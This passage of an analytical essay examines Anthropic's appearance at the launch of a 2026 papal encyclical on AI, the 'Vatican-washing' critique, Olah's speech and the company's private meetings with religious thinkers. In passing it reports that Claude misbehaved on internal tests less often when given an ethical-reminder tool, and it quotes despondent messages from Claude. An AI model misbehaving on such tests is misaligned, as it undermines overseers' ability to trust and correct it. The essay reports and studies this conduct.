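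The column also notes, citing the National Catholic Reporter, that Anthropic was "notably absent" from the companies that had signed another Vatican document on the ethical development of AI. Anthropic had therefore appeared with the pope without making that commitment. But Metzinger and van Maanen would expect a company engaged in ethics washing to sign a non-binding statement of principles, so the missing signature proves little either way.

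### Has the Church become a quieter critic?

Most of these arguments are about Anthropic's conduct or reputation. Few try to show that anybody now scrutinises the company less, and if nobody does, the appearance would be ordinary public relations rather than Vatican-washing.

Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a technology policy researcher, offers the most specific account of how the appearance might help Anthropic. Gebru quoted the opening of the passage on Bluesky, citing the website Decode39, and Awomosu quotes more of it under Jaume-Palasí's name. It calls Anthropic's "Roman moment" a "masterclass in soft-power repositioning" that shields the company from political pressure in Washington, builds its legitimacy with European regulators and opens an important market. Because she names the people the appearance should sway, others can check whether it did, but she gives no example of a regulator who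 eased off. Tangermann thinks closeness to the Vatican could instead worsen the company's troubles with the Trump administration, because Trump had recently attacked the pope.

Awomosu argues that technology companies now "acquire" the institutions most able to criticise them instead of trying to silence them. One of her examples is the California College of the Arts, where students and staff were debating what AI would do to creative work. The chipmaker Nvidia gave the college $22.5 million in February 2025, and before closing, the college set up a joint programme with the company. Similarly, she writes, the Vatican "cannot invoke its own encyclical against Anthropic without contradiction".

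A college that has accepted $22.5 million has a reason to keep quiet, which a pope does not obviously have after hosting a guest speaker. Leo had already criticised the industry with Olah on the same panel, and Winfield and colleagues reported his call for robust regulation. He could still quote paragraph 107 against Anthropic, and the invitation would make the criticism more awkward but no less consistent. Awomosu is more persuasive on intent. She admits that nobody can prove the appearance was a response to Anthropic's dispute with the government, and she argues that incentives produce the pattern she sees across the industry without secret meetings or malice. That is the weaker version of the charge, though elsewhere in the essay she calls the company's approach a "positioning move of extraordinary sophistication".

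Karen Hao, a journalist and the author of *Empire of AI*, a critical book about OpenAI, began with the same suspicion but then qualified it. Michigan Public's *AI development is driving economic inequality, says tech critic Karen Hao* (2026) has highlights from her interview with the American public radio network NPR. When she first heard that Olah would be there, she thought Anthropic was trying to "capture this religious institution", as she believes it has tried to capture the media, policymakers and the public, though she said she had not spoken to the company's leaders about this. But she said the letter "doesn't pull any punches" and is "deeply critical of companies like Anthropic". She saw the head of an old religion challenging the new ones, rather than the merger of two religions that Gebru saw. Her remarks leave open what Anthropic wanted, but they count against the idea that it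 got a softer letter or a less critical Church.

Merchant's newsletter offers a small example of the appearance drawing attention away from the encyclical. He had meant to devote that week's edition to the document, which he thought had a lot to say about technology and the dignity of workers. Anthropic's "hijacking" of it, as he put it, upset the plan, and he shared only some thoughts and a selection of passages. As a result, he gave less space to the pope's teaching on labour and scrutinised Anthropic more than he had planned.

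## Why the Vatican invited an AI company

Vatican officials wanted Anthropic because it appeared to be putting ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who also spoke at the launch, first invited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei declined, and Olah went in his place. These details come from a New York Times article of 29 September, which Hale (2026) summarises in *NYT* for a newsletter about the pope.

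Until then, outsiders had to guess at the reasons. A few days before the launch, National Catholic Reporter (2026) wrote that it was not clear why the Vatican had invited the company. Ricky Manalo, a priest who has taken part in Church meetings with AI developers, told the newspaper that the choice of Olah could signal an interest in interpretability. *Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope’s AI Encyclical Presentation* (2026) makes a similar argument, saying it is hard to imagine anyone closer to the core of the letter than a man who tries to make AI models understandable. But interpretability is unlikely to have been the main reason, because Czerny approached Amodei first. Amodei runs the company, so Czerny seems to have wanted someone who could speak for Anthropic, and Olah, who runs the interpretability research, took part only because Amodei said no.

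The officials' reason for inviting Anthropic is awkward for the Vatican. Manalo warned against treating the invitation as a Church blessing on the company, and the senior Vatican source who explained it spoke only of a wish to take part in discussions. But if officials chose Anthropic because they thought it put ethics first, they had judged its character, and the public could reasonably see the invitation as a sign of that judgement. The officials were also relying on a reputation that Anthropic had worked to build, most recently by refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its models.

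*Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope's AI Encyclical Presentation* offers a more modest reason that would be easier to defend. On this account, the Vatican chose Anthropic because the company was at least willing to admit in public that the technology industry could not solve the problem of AI alone. A company can be candid about its industry without being virtuous, and a host needs candour from someone it wants to argue with.

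### Ten years of talks with technology companies

The invitation took a new form, but it followed years of contact between the Church and the technology industry. Church officials and technology executives began meeting in Rome in about 2016, in a series called the Minerva Dialogues, named after the Roman church where Galileo stood trial. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026) describes them as annual closed-door conferences. According to Religion News Service, participants included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Pope Francis.

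Some of the early approaches came from European business executives who took their worries about AI to Francis. He asked Bishop Paul Tighe, an official in the Vatican's culture department, to follow up. Tighe became a kind of ambassador to the industry. He spoke at technology conferences such as South by Southwest in Texas and visited Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics there, heard that Francis had wanted the American Jesuit universities to do something about AI. Green therefore found Olah's invitation "a little surprising" but not unexpected.

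The Minerva Dialogues are private, so outsiders cannot tell what the executives heard or whether it changed what they did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders met Francis, are now two of the main competitors in the race that Leo calls "armed". The meetings may still have done some good, since nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without them, but the Vatican has little evidence that they did.

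The Rome Call for AI Ethics was the public result of those years, and it is the closest precedent for judging whether the Vatican's engagement restrains companies. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on bioethics, launched it in 2020. Microsoft and IBM helped promote it and were among the first to sign, and Cisco has also signed. Signers commit to ethical principles for developing AI, including transparency, inclusion and accountability.

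The Philadelphia Inquirer calls the Rome Call a "gold standard of best AI practices", but it gives no example of a signer that dropped or changed a product because of it. Signing is voluntary, and compliance would be hard to check, because a word like "transparency" does not specify how much a company must disclose. Van Maanen's complaint about ethical principles that are easy to publish and hard to enforce fits the Rome Call well. Part of Metzinger's complaint about the European guidelines fits too, since companies that were supposed to follow the Rome Call's principles also helped to launch them.

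Green worked on a similar effort in 2018, when scandals at Facebook had made ethics a popular subject in Silicon Valley. He and his colleagues at Santa Clara worked with Google and other companies on ethics materials, but the work did not always appear to make a difference. Some of the companies, which he still cannot name, "have had trouble with ethics", he told Religion News Service. He believes Anthropic is more serious, and calls the people behind its interest in ethics honest. He is well placed to know them, but he has also taken part in the company's meetings with religious thinkers, and Anthropic lists him among the outside commenters on Claude's constitution, its statement of the values it wants the model to have.

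The record of the past decade is therefore better evidence that the Vatican and technology companies had access to each other than that the companies acted with restraint. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo asks governments for binding law and independent oversight rather than relying on pledges. The Vatican cannot supply either, and a company cannot meet that demand by signing a statement in Rome.

### The case for speaking to the builders

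The Vatican's best argument starts from how little power a pope has over a technology company. Leo can ask Catholics for religious assent, but he cannot fine Anthropic or order it to slow down. To change how companies behave, he has to persuade the people who run them, which requires contact, or persuade voters and governments to compel them. Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, told critics in The Philadelphia Inquirer that those who create the technology "also have to bear responsibility", and so the Church needs to talk to them.

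Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, has taken part in the Vatican's talks with the industry. He told reporters after the launch that technology leaders had seen something in their own work that concerned or even frightened them, and had asked the Church for partnership. He said it would be "morally reprehensible for us to not partner with them", according to National Catholic Reporter. He thinks the Church has to influence the technology now, while it is still developing, or lose the chance.

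McGuire's word "partner" implies a closer relationship than Ciucci's "talk". A partner usually shares a goal and some of the responsibility for reaching it, and may feel bound to hold back criticism. Leo's phrase "walk together" was more careful. He said the Church wished "with humility and frankness" to join conversations about AI, but had no technical answers and did not want to displace experts. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, also thought the Church could learn from such contact, and told National Catholic Reporter that it was a crucial time for Catholics to understand the technology.

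Leo's speech is the best evidence that people can talk to a company without softening their criticism. After thanking Olah, he compared AI with nuclear weapons. According to the full text from the Holy See Press Office, he said the Church works for nuclear disarmament because it knows that every great technical power can affect people's lives and must therefore come with "adequate moral discernment and public control". He said AI had to be disarmed "in a similar sense" and, like nuclear energy, had to serve everyone and the common good.

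It was a severe comparison to make in front of a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments control nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most of the leading AI systems. Leo's call for public control of AI would therefore require companies like Anthropic to give up control, or at least share it. The speech as a whole made his discontent with the industry clear, and in it he also said he had heard "the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made".

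The confrontation was limited, though. Leo named no company, did not say how he and Olah differed, and asked Olah no question that he had to answer. The pope's warnings applied to the industry in general, so an executive could hear them all and suppose he meant other companies. Criticism made in a company's presence is still criticism, but it is more useful if the company can tell which parts apply to it.

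Olah does seem to have taken at least one passage seriously. According to The Catholic Herald, he nearly withdrew after reading an advance copy because Leo's position on AI consciousness alarmed him. He presumably had the copy because he was going to speak, since many bishops received only summaries. In that small way, the invitation had the effect its defenders say such invitations have, because someone who builds the technology read the letter and had to decide whether he could appear beside it.

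Anna Rowlands, the theologian who presented the letter's main themes, defends the arrangement as part of how Catholic social teaching works. In an account of the launch published by Durham University (2026), she writes that the pope presented his text "in the presence of the very industry it sought to critique". She knew from questions about the panel and about a pope's competence to discuss AI that the letter would be controversial, and she writes, "And that's OK." In her view, the text should both offer ideas from a particular tradition as a stimulus and encourage debate among people with different views of the common good, and the panel's job was to explore both.

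Rowlands's speech at the launch had made the same case in more theological terms. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, she described the Church's social doctrine as an invitation into "a wide communal space of encounter", where people search together for truth and justice. A launch with only churchmen on the platform would have fitted that description poorly. But her argument supports inviting the industry's victims and critics just as strongly as it supports inviting Olah.

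Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, made a more practical argument that reverses the washing charge. He told Religion News Service before the launch that Olah's presence would lend the encyclical "a kind of credibility", because one of the world's leading figures in understanding AI would be speaking alongside the pope. People in Silicon Valley who would never open a papal letter might open this one. Camosy is no more neutral than Green, because he organised a legal brief by Catholic scholars in support of Anthropic. Still, he is right that credibility could pass in both directions, and the Vatican had its own reasons to want a famous guest. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the Church's handling of clerical sexual abuse had diminished it, and that AI gave it a chance to reassert its moral authority.

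### One company on the platform

These arguments explain why the Church should talk to AI companies, but they explain less well why it should do so on a stage. Executives and clergy could already talk at the Minerva Dialogues, and the pope could have criticised Anthropic to Olah in a private audience. Although outsiders cannot hold either side to what it said in private, private talks do not give a company a photograph with the pope.

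Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the relationship made him "nervous". He had no doubt that the leading AI companies would gladly use religious communities to get an "ethical imprimatur" for what they do. An imprimatur is a bishop's permission to publish a book, and Manalo said the Church was not giving that kind of approval. Carozza also chairs the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Facebook's owner, Meta, and he has some experience of how an outside body can make a technology company look respectable. He did not condemn the invitation outright, and said that on the most charitable view it was good to remember that the Church is not against technology.

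Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a well-known industry critic, raised a different worry. In Rome for a Vatican conference four days before the launch, he told reporters that unease about Anthropic's presence was a "valid concern". He welcomed the company's interest in ethics, but worried that people might take the appearance as support for the idea that building superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as researchers can understand what it is thinking. He said nobody yet knows how to control such systems. His objection would apply even if Anthropic were as ethical as it claims, because a well-meaning company could still be wrong about what makes its products safe. Manalo saw Olah's speciality as a point in favour of the invitation, but it makes Harris's worry more serious.

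The Vatican added to the problem by inviting only one company. AI firms and their political allies disagree about regulation, and Anthropic has publicly supported more of it. David Sacks, President Trump's lead AI adviser at the time, accused the company of frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Religion News Service suggests that the invitation might inadvertently draw the Vatican into this dispute. The Church looked more like Anthropic's ally than it would have if it had hosted several companies.

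Green mainly defends the choice of company. He told National Catholic Reporter that Olah was "probably the right person" of all those the Vatican could have picked from the AI industry. He cited Anthropic's refusal to accept certain military uses as evidence that it had taken an ethical position and held to it despite some harm to itself. "By no means are they perfect," he said of the company, "and they would admit that they're not perfect." He also thought the invitation showed that the Church would talk to people "across great divides" about how AI should work in the world.

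Green makes a fair case for Olah if there had to be one AI executive. Olah was willing to discuss the industry's faults, he had already spent time with Catholic thinkers, and Sullivan found him a good listener. But Green compares him only with other people in the industry, and does not show that one company should have had the industry's only seat or that the seats beside Olah should have gone to cardinals and theologians.

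Leo said in his speech that a future for the whole human family could be built only together, by "those who design systems and those affected by them", and by richer and poorer countries. The Vatican invited a company that designs systems. It could also have invited a data worker, or an executive from Microsoft or IBM, both of which had at least signed the Rome Call, without softening the letter.

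## Anthropic's own case and its qualified supporters

Anthropic declined to comment when the Guardian asked about Vatican-washing. Companies often do this, but it fits badly with a speech in which Olah asked for critics who "will tell the labs when we are failing". Anthropic's side of the argument therefore has to come from two texts it had already published, the speech and *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), which explained six days before the launch why the company was talking to religious groups.

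### Olah's argument

Olah said that every frontier lab, "including Anthropic", works under pressures that can conflict with doing right, and acknowledged that this might sound strange from the co-founder of an AI company. He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believes many people at the labs mean well, but said that "we will always be influenced by those incentives", however sincere anyone is. He therefore called it "enormously important" to have people outside those incentives who pay close attention and say hard things.

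The argument suited a Catholic audience. *The Encyclical and the Lab*, Lvovsky's close reading of the letter and the speech, compares it to "structures of sin", an idea Catholic social thought has used since John Paul II. According to this idea, institutions can make wrongdoing almost automatic, whatever the individuals in them intend.

Olah's second argument concerned knowledge rather than motives. He said it was a mistake to think that computer scientists like him were the best people to handle AI. Engineers design every part of an aeroplane, but AI models grow from an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech, and he compared making them to bringing a fictional character to life. Mathematics and programming make that possible, but he saw the choice of character, and how it should deal with the world, as questions for religion, philosophy, the humanities and society at large.

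The two arguments support different roles for outsiders. Advisers can supply knowledge that a lab lacks, and the lab can decide which advice to take. But if the lab cannot fully trust its own motives, it needs someone who can stop it from acting on them.

Anthropic's statement is almost entirely about advisers. By mid-May the company had talked to clergy, ethicists and other thinkers belonging to over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, mostly about how good character forms and how it holds up under pressure. At one session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then tried an experiment based on this idea, giving Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions. With the tool built into its decision-making,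 Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though the researchers could not yet say how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool.

An idea from outside the company changed what its researchers did, which is good evidence that the talks were more than publicity. But Anthropic itself chose the idea, ran the test and judged the results. A participant in one of the meetings told Scientific American that everyone there was "very interested in listening", but that there was also "a question of what do we do with this information".

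### Three questions for the Church

Olah named three questions on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed. The first was the duty to the global poor. If AI displaces human labour on a very large scale, he said, supporting the people who lose their work will be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". He expected sharing the gains between countries to be harder still, because a handful of wealthy nations develop the technology. "We do not have a mechanism for this," he said.

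His second question was what it would mean for people and families to flourish in a world full of AI models. He said that parents already worry about their children's minds and workers about their futures, and that a lab cannot answer such questions. His third question was about the nature of the models. His team had found internal states in them that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and other emotions.

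Oliver Meier argues in *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank, that Olah was passing to the Church problems that belonged to the industry. Meier had hoped for an "Oppenheimer moment", referring to the physicist who helped build the atomic bomb and then used his standing in Washington to argue for controls on it. Instead, he writes, Olah pointed to incentives, said outsiders should hold companies to account, and left the Church to deal with the damage. Meier contrasts this with Leo's statement that people who design or finance systems that exploit human weakness "bear a moral responsibility that cannot be ignored".

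Meier's criticism is strongest on the second question. A lab cannot say what makes a good family life, but it decides how its chatbot talks to a lonely teenager and whether the chatbot encourages long conversations. Lvovsky reaches a similar conclusion from paragraph 104 of the letter, where Leo argues that the design of any system contains a view of what people are and what matters about them. If Leo is right, nobody can leave the technical questions to the lab and the moral ones to the Church.

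Meier is less fair to Olah on the global poor. He calls Olah's answer a shrug, but no single company could distribute the gains of AI among countries, and Olah was right that no system exists for doing it. Olah could still have said what Anthropic would contribute, particularly as the company announced three days later that investors had valued it at $965 billion.

### What the admission is worth

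No leader of a major AI company had made this case on such a large platform, according to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*. Olah said in front of the pope that Anthropic's incentives may lead it astray, and critics can quote him whenever that happens.

Critics could immediately quote Olah's confession against Anthropic, as The Contrarian did in discussing the company's abandoned promise to pause training. Lvovsky asks whether the broken promise makes the confession "more honest or more damning". Olah would have had a better claim to honesty if he had mentioned the promise. He gave no example of Anthropic giving in to pressure, and by speaking of "every frontier AI lab" he attributed the fault to the industry.

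An admission of this kind can also win trust, because it sounds like something a dishonest company would never say, yet it leaves the company free to do as it likes. Olah asked for "informed critics", and outsiders can learn much of what matters only from the labs. But he made no pledge in Rome. He did not offer critics access to the company or promise that it would answer them. In Anthropic's version of the speech, he wants people who "insist on safety", a phrase missing from the Vatican's text, *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026). Even in that stronger version, those people have no power to require anything of the company.

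He gave workers no role either, describing them as people whom AI may displace and whom others must then support. His closing appeal was to religious communities, civil society, scholars, governments and "all people of good will". Trade unions would count as civil society, but he did not mention them. Anthropic's list of the groups it planned to consult next does not mention them either. It names legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. Anthropic says that many of the conversations will turn to how AI is changing work.

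An article for CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, sums up the difference as "the encyclical names mechanisms, Anthropic names the urgency." The mechanisms it attributes to Leo include workers' representatives with real bargaining power, public hearings, antitrust action and treaty bodies that can enforce their decisions. This makes the encyclical sound more detailed than it is, since Leo leaves most of the specifics to others. But he does ask for binding law and independent oversight, and Olah asked for neither.

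Other omissions are easier to excuse. Lvovsky lists AI's environmental impact, the data workers and the pope's call to "disarm". Meier adds war, and is puzzled that Olah did not mention Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted, which would have helped him. Both writers acknowledge that Olah had only a few minutes to respond to a very long letter. Lvovsky also says that Olah presented Anthropic as if it were not a business. This is a little unfair, because commercial pressure was the first item on Olah's list. The shortage of time explains why he left out so many subjects, but he could still have made a pledge in one sentence.

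The larger weakness is in the argument itself, because if commercial and geopolitical pressures can sway sincere people, they can probably also make a company ignore its critics. Olah's premises therefore support binding rules better than they support the conclusion he drew. He came closest to saying so when he included governments among those who should "push events in a better direction". Anthropic has supported regulation elsewhere, but Olah did not use the pope's platform to argue for it.

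### Carozza and Furlong

People who had met Anthropic's staff tended to believe them. A Christian academic who attended two gatherings at the company's San Francisco headquarters wrote in the Jesuit magazine America (2026) that the staff had "a genuine desire to dialogue and partner". The academic also wrote that the encyclical was not primarily an occasion for celebration, because the dangers behind it were grave and perhaps existential. This testimony is first-hand but comes from a guest of the company, and Olah's argument makes sincerity less important anyway.

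Paolo Carozza, the Notre Dame law professor who had said the relationship made him nervous, thinks Anthropic's brand benefits from being close to the Church. He also sees a risk that the exchanges will amount to "feelgood" talk, but he came to believe that dialogue is necessary. He therefore agrees with one of the critics' main points, that some of the Church's credibility passes to the company, but does not conclude that the Church should have stayed away.

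Carozza has ties to both sides of such exchanges, which gives him good reason to ask what a conversation obliges a company to do. He belongs to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, which advises the Vatican, and he called the encyclical "a profound and prophetic document" in comments published by Notre Dame. He also chairs the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds through a trust. Meta has agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its broader advice on policy. Critics have called the board a fig leaf, and its powers are narrow, but nobody Anthropic consulted about Claude's character had a comparable power to overrule the company.

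The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Scientific American that religious language and imagery around AI, whether deliberate or not, can make honest conversation harder. Olah's speech was full of such language, including "discernment", "our common home" and "magnificent humanity". Borrowing the letter's words was courteous to his hosts, but it also made the two sides sound closer than they were.

Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, takes Anthropic at its word for now but has reservations about how a stock market listing would affect the company. A listed company must answer to many shareholders, many of whom bought in the hope of growth, and report its results to them every quarter. A listing would therefore strengthen the first pressure on Olah's list, even if nobody at Anthropic changed their mind.

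Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The listing raised $81.3 billion and a private share sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. Critics told NPR that the listing would test that commitment. Olah had explained in May why such assurances about intentions are not enough.

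### Wagman's case for government action

*The Pope and Anthropic agree* (Wagman, 2026) treats the appearance as evidence for governments to act on, whether or not Anthropic is sincere. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She argues that when the people who build the most capable AI systems say they cannot govern themselves alone, the remaining question is whether governments will design a system of oversight before a crisis or after one. She also quotes Amodei's remark that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

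She regards the labs' safety policies as serious but limited, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to disclose. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and makes nobody safer. Governments are in the same position, because none can credibly restrain its own companies while China or another major AI power remains unrestrained. Companies and governments all understand the risk, but none has a reason to take on the full burden of reducing it.

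Leo compared AI with nuclear weapons. Wagman thinks this is the wrong model, because nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure spread around the world. She prefers the example of finance, where banks compete fiercely across borders but all face risks that none of them can contain alone. Her plan has several stages:

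- Governments agree on broad norms for the risks that nearly everyone already accepts.
- They turn the norms into criteria about real-world outcomes, since technical rules would be out of date within months.
- Independent panels, with members from the public and private sectors, judge whether companies and states meet the criteria.
- Those that comply gain trust and access to markets, and those that do not face rising costs.

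Wagman says the financial system changed behaviour on a large scale without waiting decades for a treaty, though she admits it is far from perfect. But the FATF's published lists of countries that fall short hurt those countries because their banks depend on dealing with banks elsewhere. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which can more easily ignore a coalition's disapproval. Wagman calls an understanding between the two essential but offers no method for reaching one. CEPA is more pessimistic and describes the United States as the country most able to build such a system and least willing to do so.

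Anthropic has moved some way towards her position. Within two weeks of the encyclical, it called for a global pause or slowdown in AI development, as the National Catholic Register noted. A pause that also binds its rivals would disadvantage the company far less than the unilateral pause it had promised and then abandoned.

Meier, who thought the speech evasive, agrees with Wagman that governments must impose the rules. They disagree about the industry's part in writing them. Wagman wants governments to involve the people who built the systems, because they know from the inside how the systems fail. Meier thinks Olah's performance in Rome showed how little help governments should expect from them.

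## Whether Anthropic influenced the Church, and the dispute over AI consciousness

Olah's third question at the launch, about the nature of AI models, was one that Anthropic had been discussing privately with religious thinkers since autumn 2025. One purpose of the talks was to raise the possibility that its Claude models are conscious or have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake and can be wronged. Elizabeth Dias reported this in the New York Times on 29 September 2026, after interviewing Olah and 20 participants. She also reported that Olah nearly withdrew from the launch because of what the pope had written on the subject, and that his team then lobbied the pope's advisers about it.

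Before Dias's report, critics had mostly accused Anthropic of using the Church's reputation to improve its own. The report suggested that the company had also wanted to change the Church's views. Evidence of that aim can weaken the earlier accusation, because a company that only wants to be seen with a pope has little reason to argue with him.

### The private meetings

The programme began with calls and small meetings, and from March 2026 Anthropic also held two-day seminars. The programme's other purpose was to get advice on forming Claude's character. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes how people joined. Greg Cootsona received an email. He is a Presbyterian minister who runs AI and Faith, a group that advises technology companies on ethics. Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University joined through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Green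 thinks the company had realised that its power was outgrowing its "in-house wisdom".

In AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, Cootsona gives a first-hand account of one seminar. He and 14 other Christian scholars met with at least four Anthropic staff at the company's San Francisco headquarters on the afternoon of 30 March and all of 31 March. One problem they discussed was what Claude should say to a user in despair. They heard that a Catholic at another discussion had wanted Claude to remind such a person that they are a child of God and can repent. A Buddhist there had replied that the trouble is attachment and that people have no soul. Somebody at the seminar suggested that Claude could learn to combine the two answers, and Cootsona wondered how.

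The staff also described Claude sounding despondent. Cootsona copied down some of its messages, including "I am broken. I cannot fix this" and "I have uninstalled myself again". He heard that abuse from users could lead to such replies, and saw that the abuse pained the staff. Claude was trained on human writing, which contains many despairing sentences, so these messages are weak evidence that it feels anything. But they show how a discussion of Claude's character could turn into one about its moral status, because an engineer can treat such a message as a fault to fix or wonder whether Claude is suffering.

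A participant quoted by Business Report (2026) said that some Anthropic staff "really don't want to rule out" that they are creating a creature to whom they owe a moral duty, while others did not find that way of thinking useful. Participants also discussed whether a chatbot could be called a "child of God". According to Beliefnet (2026), some senior staff became visibly emotional about how AI had developed so far and where it might lead.

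Green remembers the emphasis differently. He said AI sentience was not central to the meetings and the main question was how to make Claude behave itself. His account and Dias's can both be right, since he attended only some of the sessions and a subject can matter to the host without filling the agenda. The format also gave Anthropic a subtler influence. Notre Dame philosopher Meghan Sullivan told the Associated Press that at her meeting the company first explained its models in lay terms and the religious thinkers then responded (ABC News, *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026). One participant said most of the discussion time at the March seminar went to the interpretability team. People with no technical training were therefore learning what Claude is from researchers who were finding emotion-like states in it.

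### Nondisclosure agreements and dinner

Many participants signed nondisclosure agreements, according to Hale's summary of the Times report. Anthropic says it lifted them over the summer. The rules seem to have varied, because Cootsona describes the March seminar as held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there.

Companies often ask visitors to sign such agreements, and Anthropic may have been showing its guests unpublished work. But secrecy fit poorly with the letter, in which Leo asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks that companies build into AI. It fit just as poorly with Olah's speech, in which he asked for "informed critics", because some of the best-informed people outside the company were not then free to describe what they had learned there.

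The secrecy also makes the programme look less like publicity, since meetings that guests cannot mention improve nobody's reputation. Anthropic did announce the talks six days before the launch, in its statement about widening the conversation. It wrote there about character and moral formation, and said it wanted to share its views on the effects of AI and how to address the risks. It did not mention consciousness or moral status, so the statement disclosed only one of the programme's two aims.

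The hospitality drew more mockery. One evening in April, an Anthropic executive took a group of religious thinkers to an expensive tasting-menu restaurant in San Francisco. The guests left with mugs, thank-you notes written by hand and copies of Claude's constitution bound in orange. Several recipients thought Anthropic had designed the bound copies to look like scripture, according to the Cosmos Institute. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained on X that the company had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements while "wining & dining them to the max". Hale adds that many of these scholars are working class by Silicon Valley standards and that such treatment can be intoxicating.

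Academic seminars often end with a good dinner, and nobody has shown that these dinners changed a theologian's mind. Decosimo's complaint is stronger when he considers the hospitality together with the promise to keep quiet, because a guest who has accepted generous treatment and made that promise is in a weak position to criticise the host.

Green said some of the Christians at the March seminar had at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. He became convinced it was not, and he rejects the washing charge, saying, "It's sincere, from what I can tell." He argues that religious thinkers would quickly notice if Anthropic were pretending, and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. But people can sincerely want advice and also hope their advisers will adopt their view. Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether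 executives mean what they say. She would rather look at what they do and at their business incentives.

### The Faith-AI Covenant

Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies also met religious leaders in New York around the end of April 2026 for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that works on extremism and human trafficking, organised the roundtable and planned further meetings in cities including Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Mormon organisations took part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026).

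Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later went into British politics, is a key partner in the project. She wants it to produce a set of norms, informed by many faiths, that companies will follow. "Regulation can't keep up with this," she said, whereas religious leaders have experience in looking after people's "moral safety".

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, said such efforts were at best a distraction and at worst "diverting attention from things that really matter". She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal principles of ethics, discovered that none existed, and is now trying religion to handle the grey areas. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, says the companies assume they will build these systems and ask only how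 to make the result good. He wants people to ask first whether to build them at all.

Baker's objection also applies to Olah's speech. Olah told the Vatican audience that the religious leaders Anthropic had met shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", but Anthropic is one of the few companies that decide whether it is coming. Chowdhury's criticism is harder to assess because the project has not yet produced its norms, so nobody can tell whether they will displace anything. But Shields offers voluntary principles because regulation is slow, which is much the same thing Metzinger complained about in Brussels.

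Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks the companies misunderstand religion. He told the Associated Press that they treat it as a rule book from which to extract moral principles, although many believers do not see their faith primarily as a system of ethics. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Anthropic is less open to this criticism, because it asks how traditions form character and says it does not want to align Claude with any single one. But the suggestion that Claude should merge Catholic and Buddhist advice to a despairing person is the kind of averaging that worries Keane.

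### Did Anthropic shape the letter?

The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Corey Quinn, who comments on the cloud-computing business. Quinn said that getting the pope to "canonize your product's specific technical limitations" was "the single greatest act of vendor lobbying I have ever seen". Kyle Saunders, who writes a newsletter about AI and politics, went further with the headline "Anthropic Wrote the Papal Encyclical".

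The case that Anthropic influenced the Church depends on similar vocabulary. Leo writes in paragraph 98 that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", and that much about their inner workings remains unknown. Saunders points out in *AIPolitics 17* that Olah had described AI this way for years before he stood beside the pope and cited him on how mysterious the models are.

Saunders is right about the resemblance. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he said Olah was fond of using. He compared making them to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but do not design the result. Leo's sentence has the same comparison in the same order, with "cultivated" in place of "grown".

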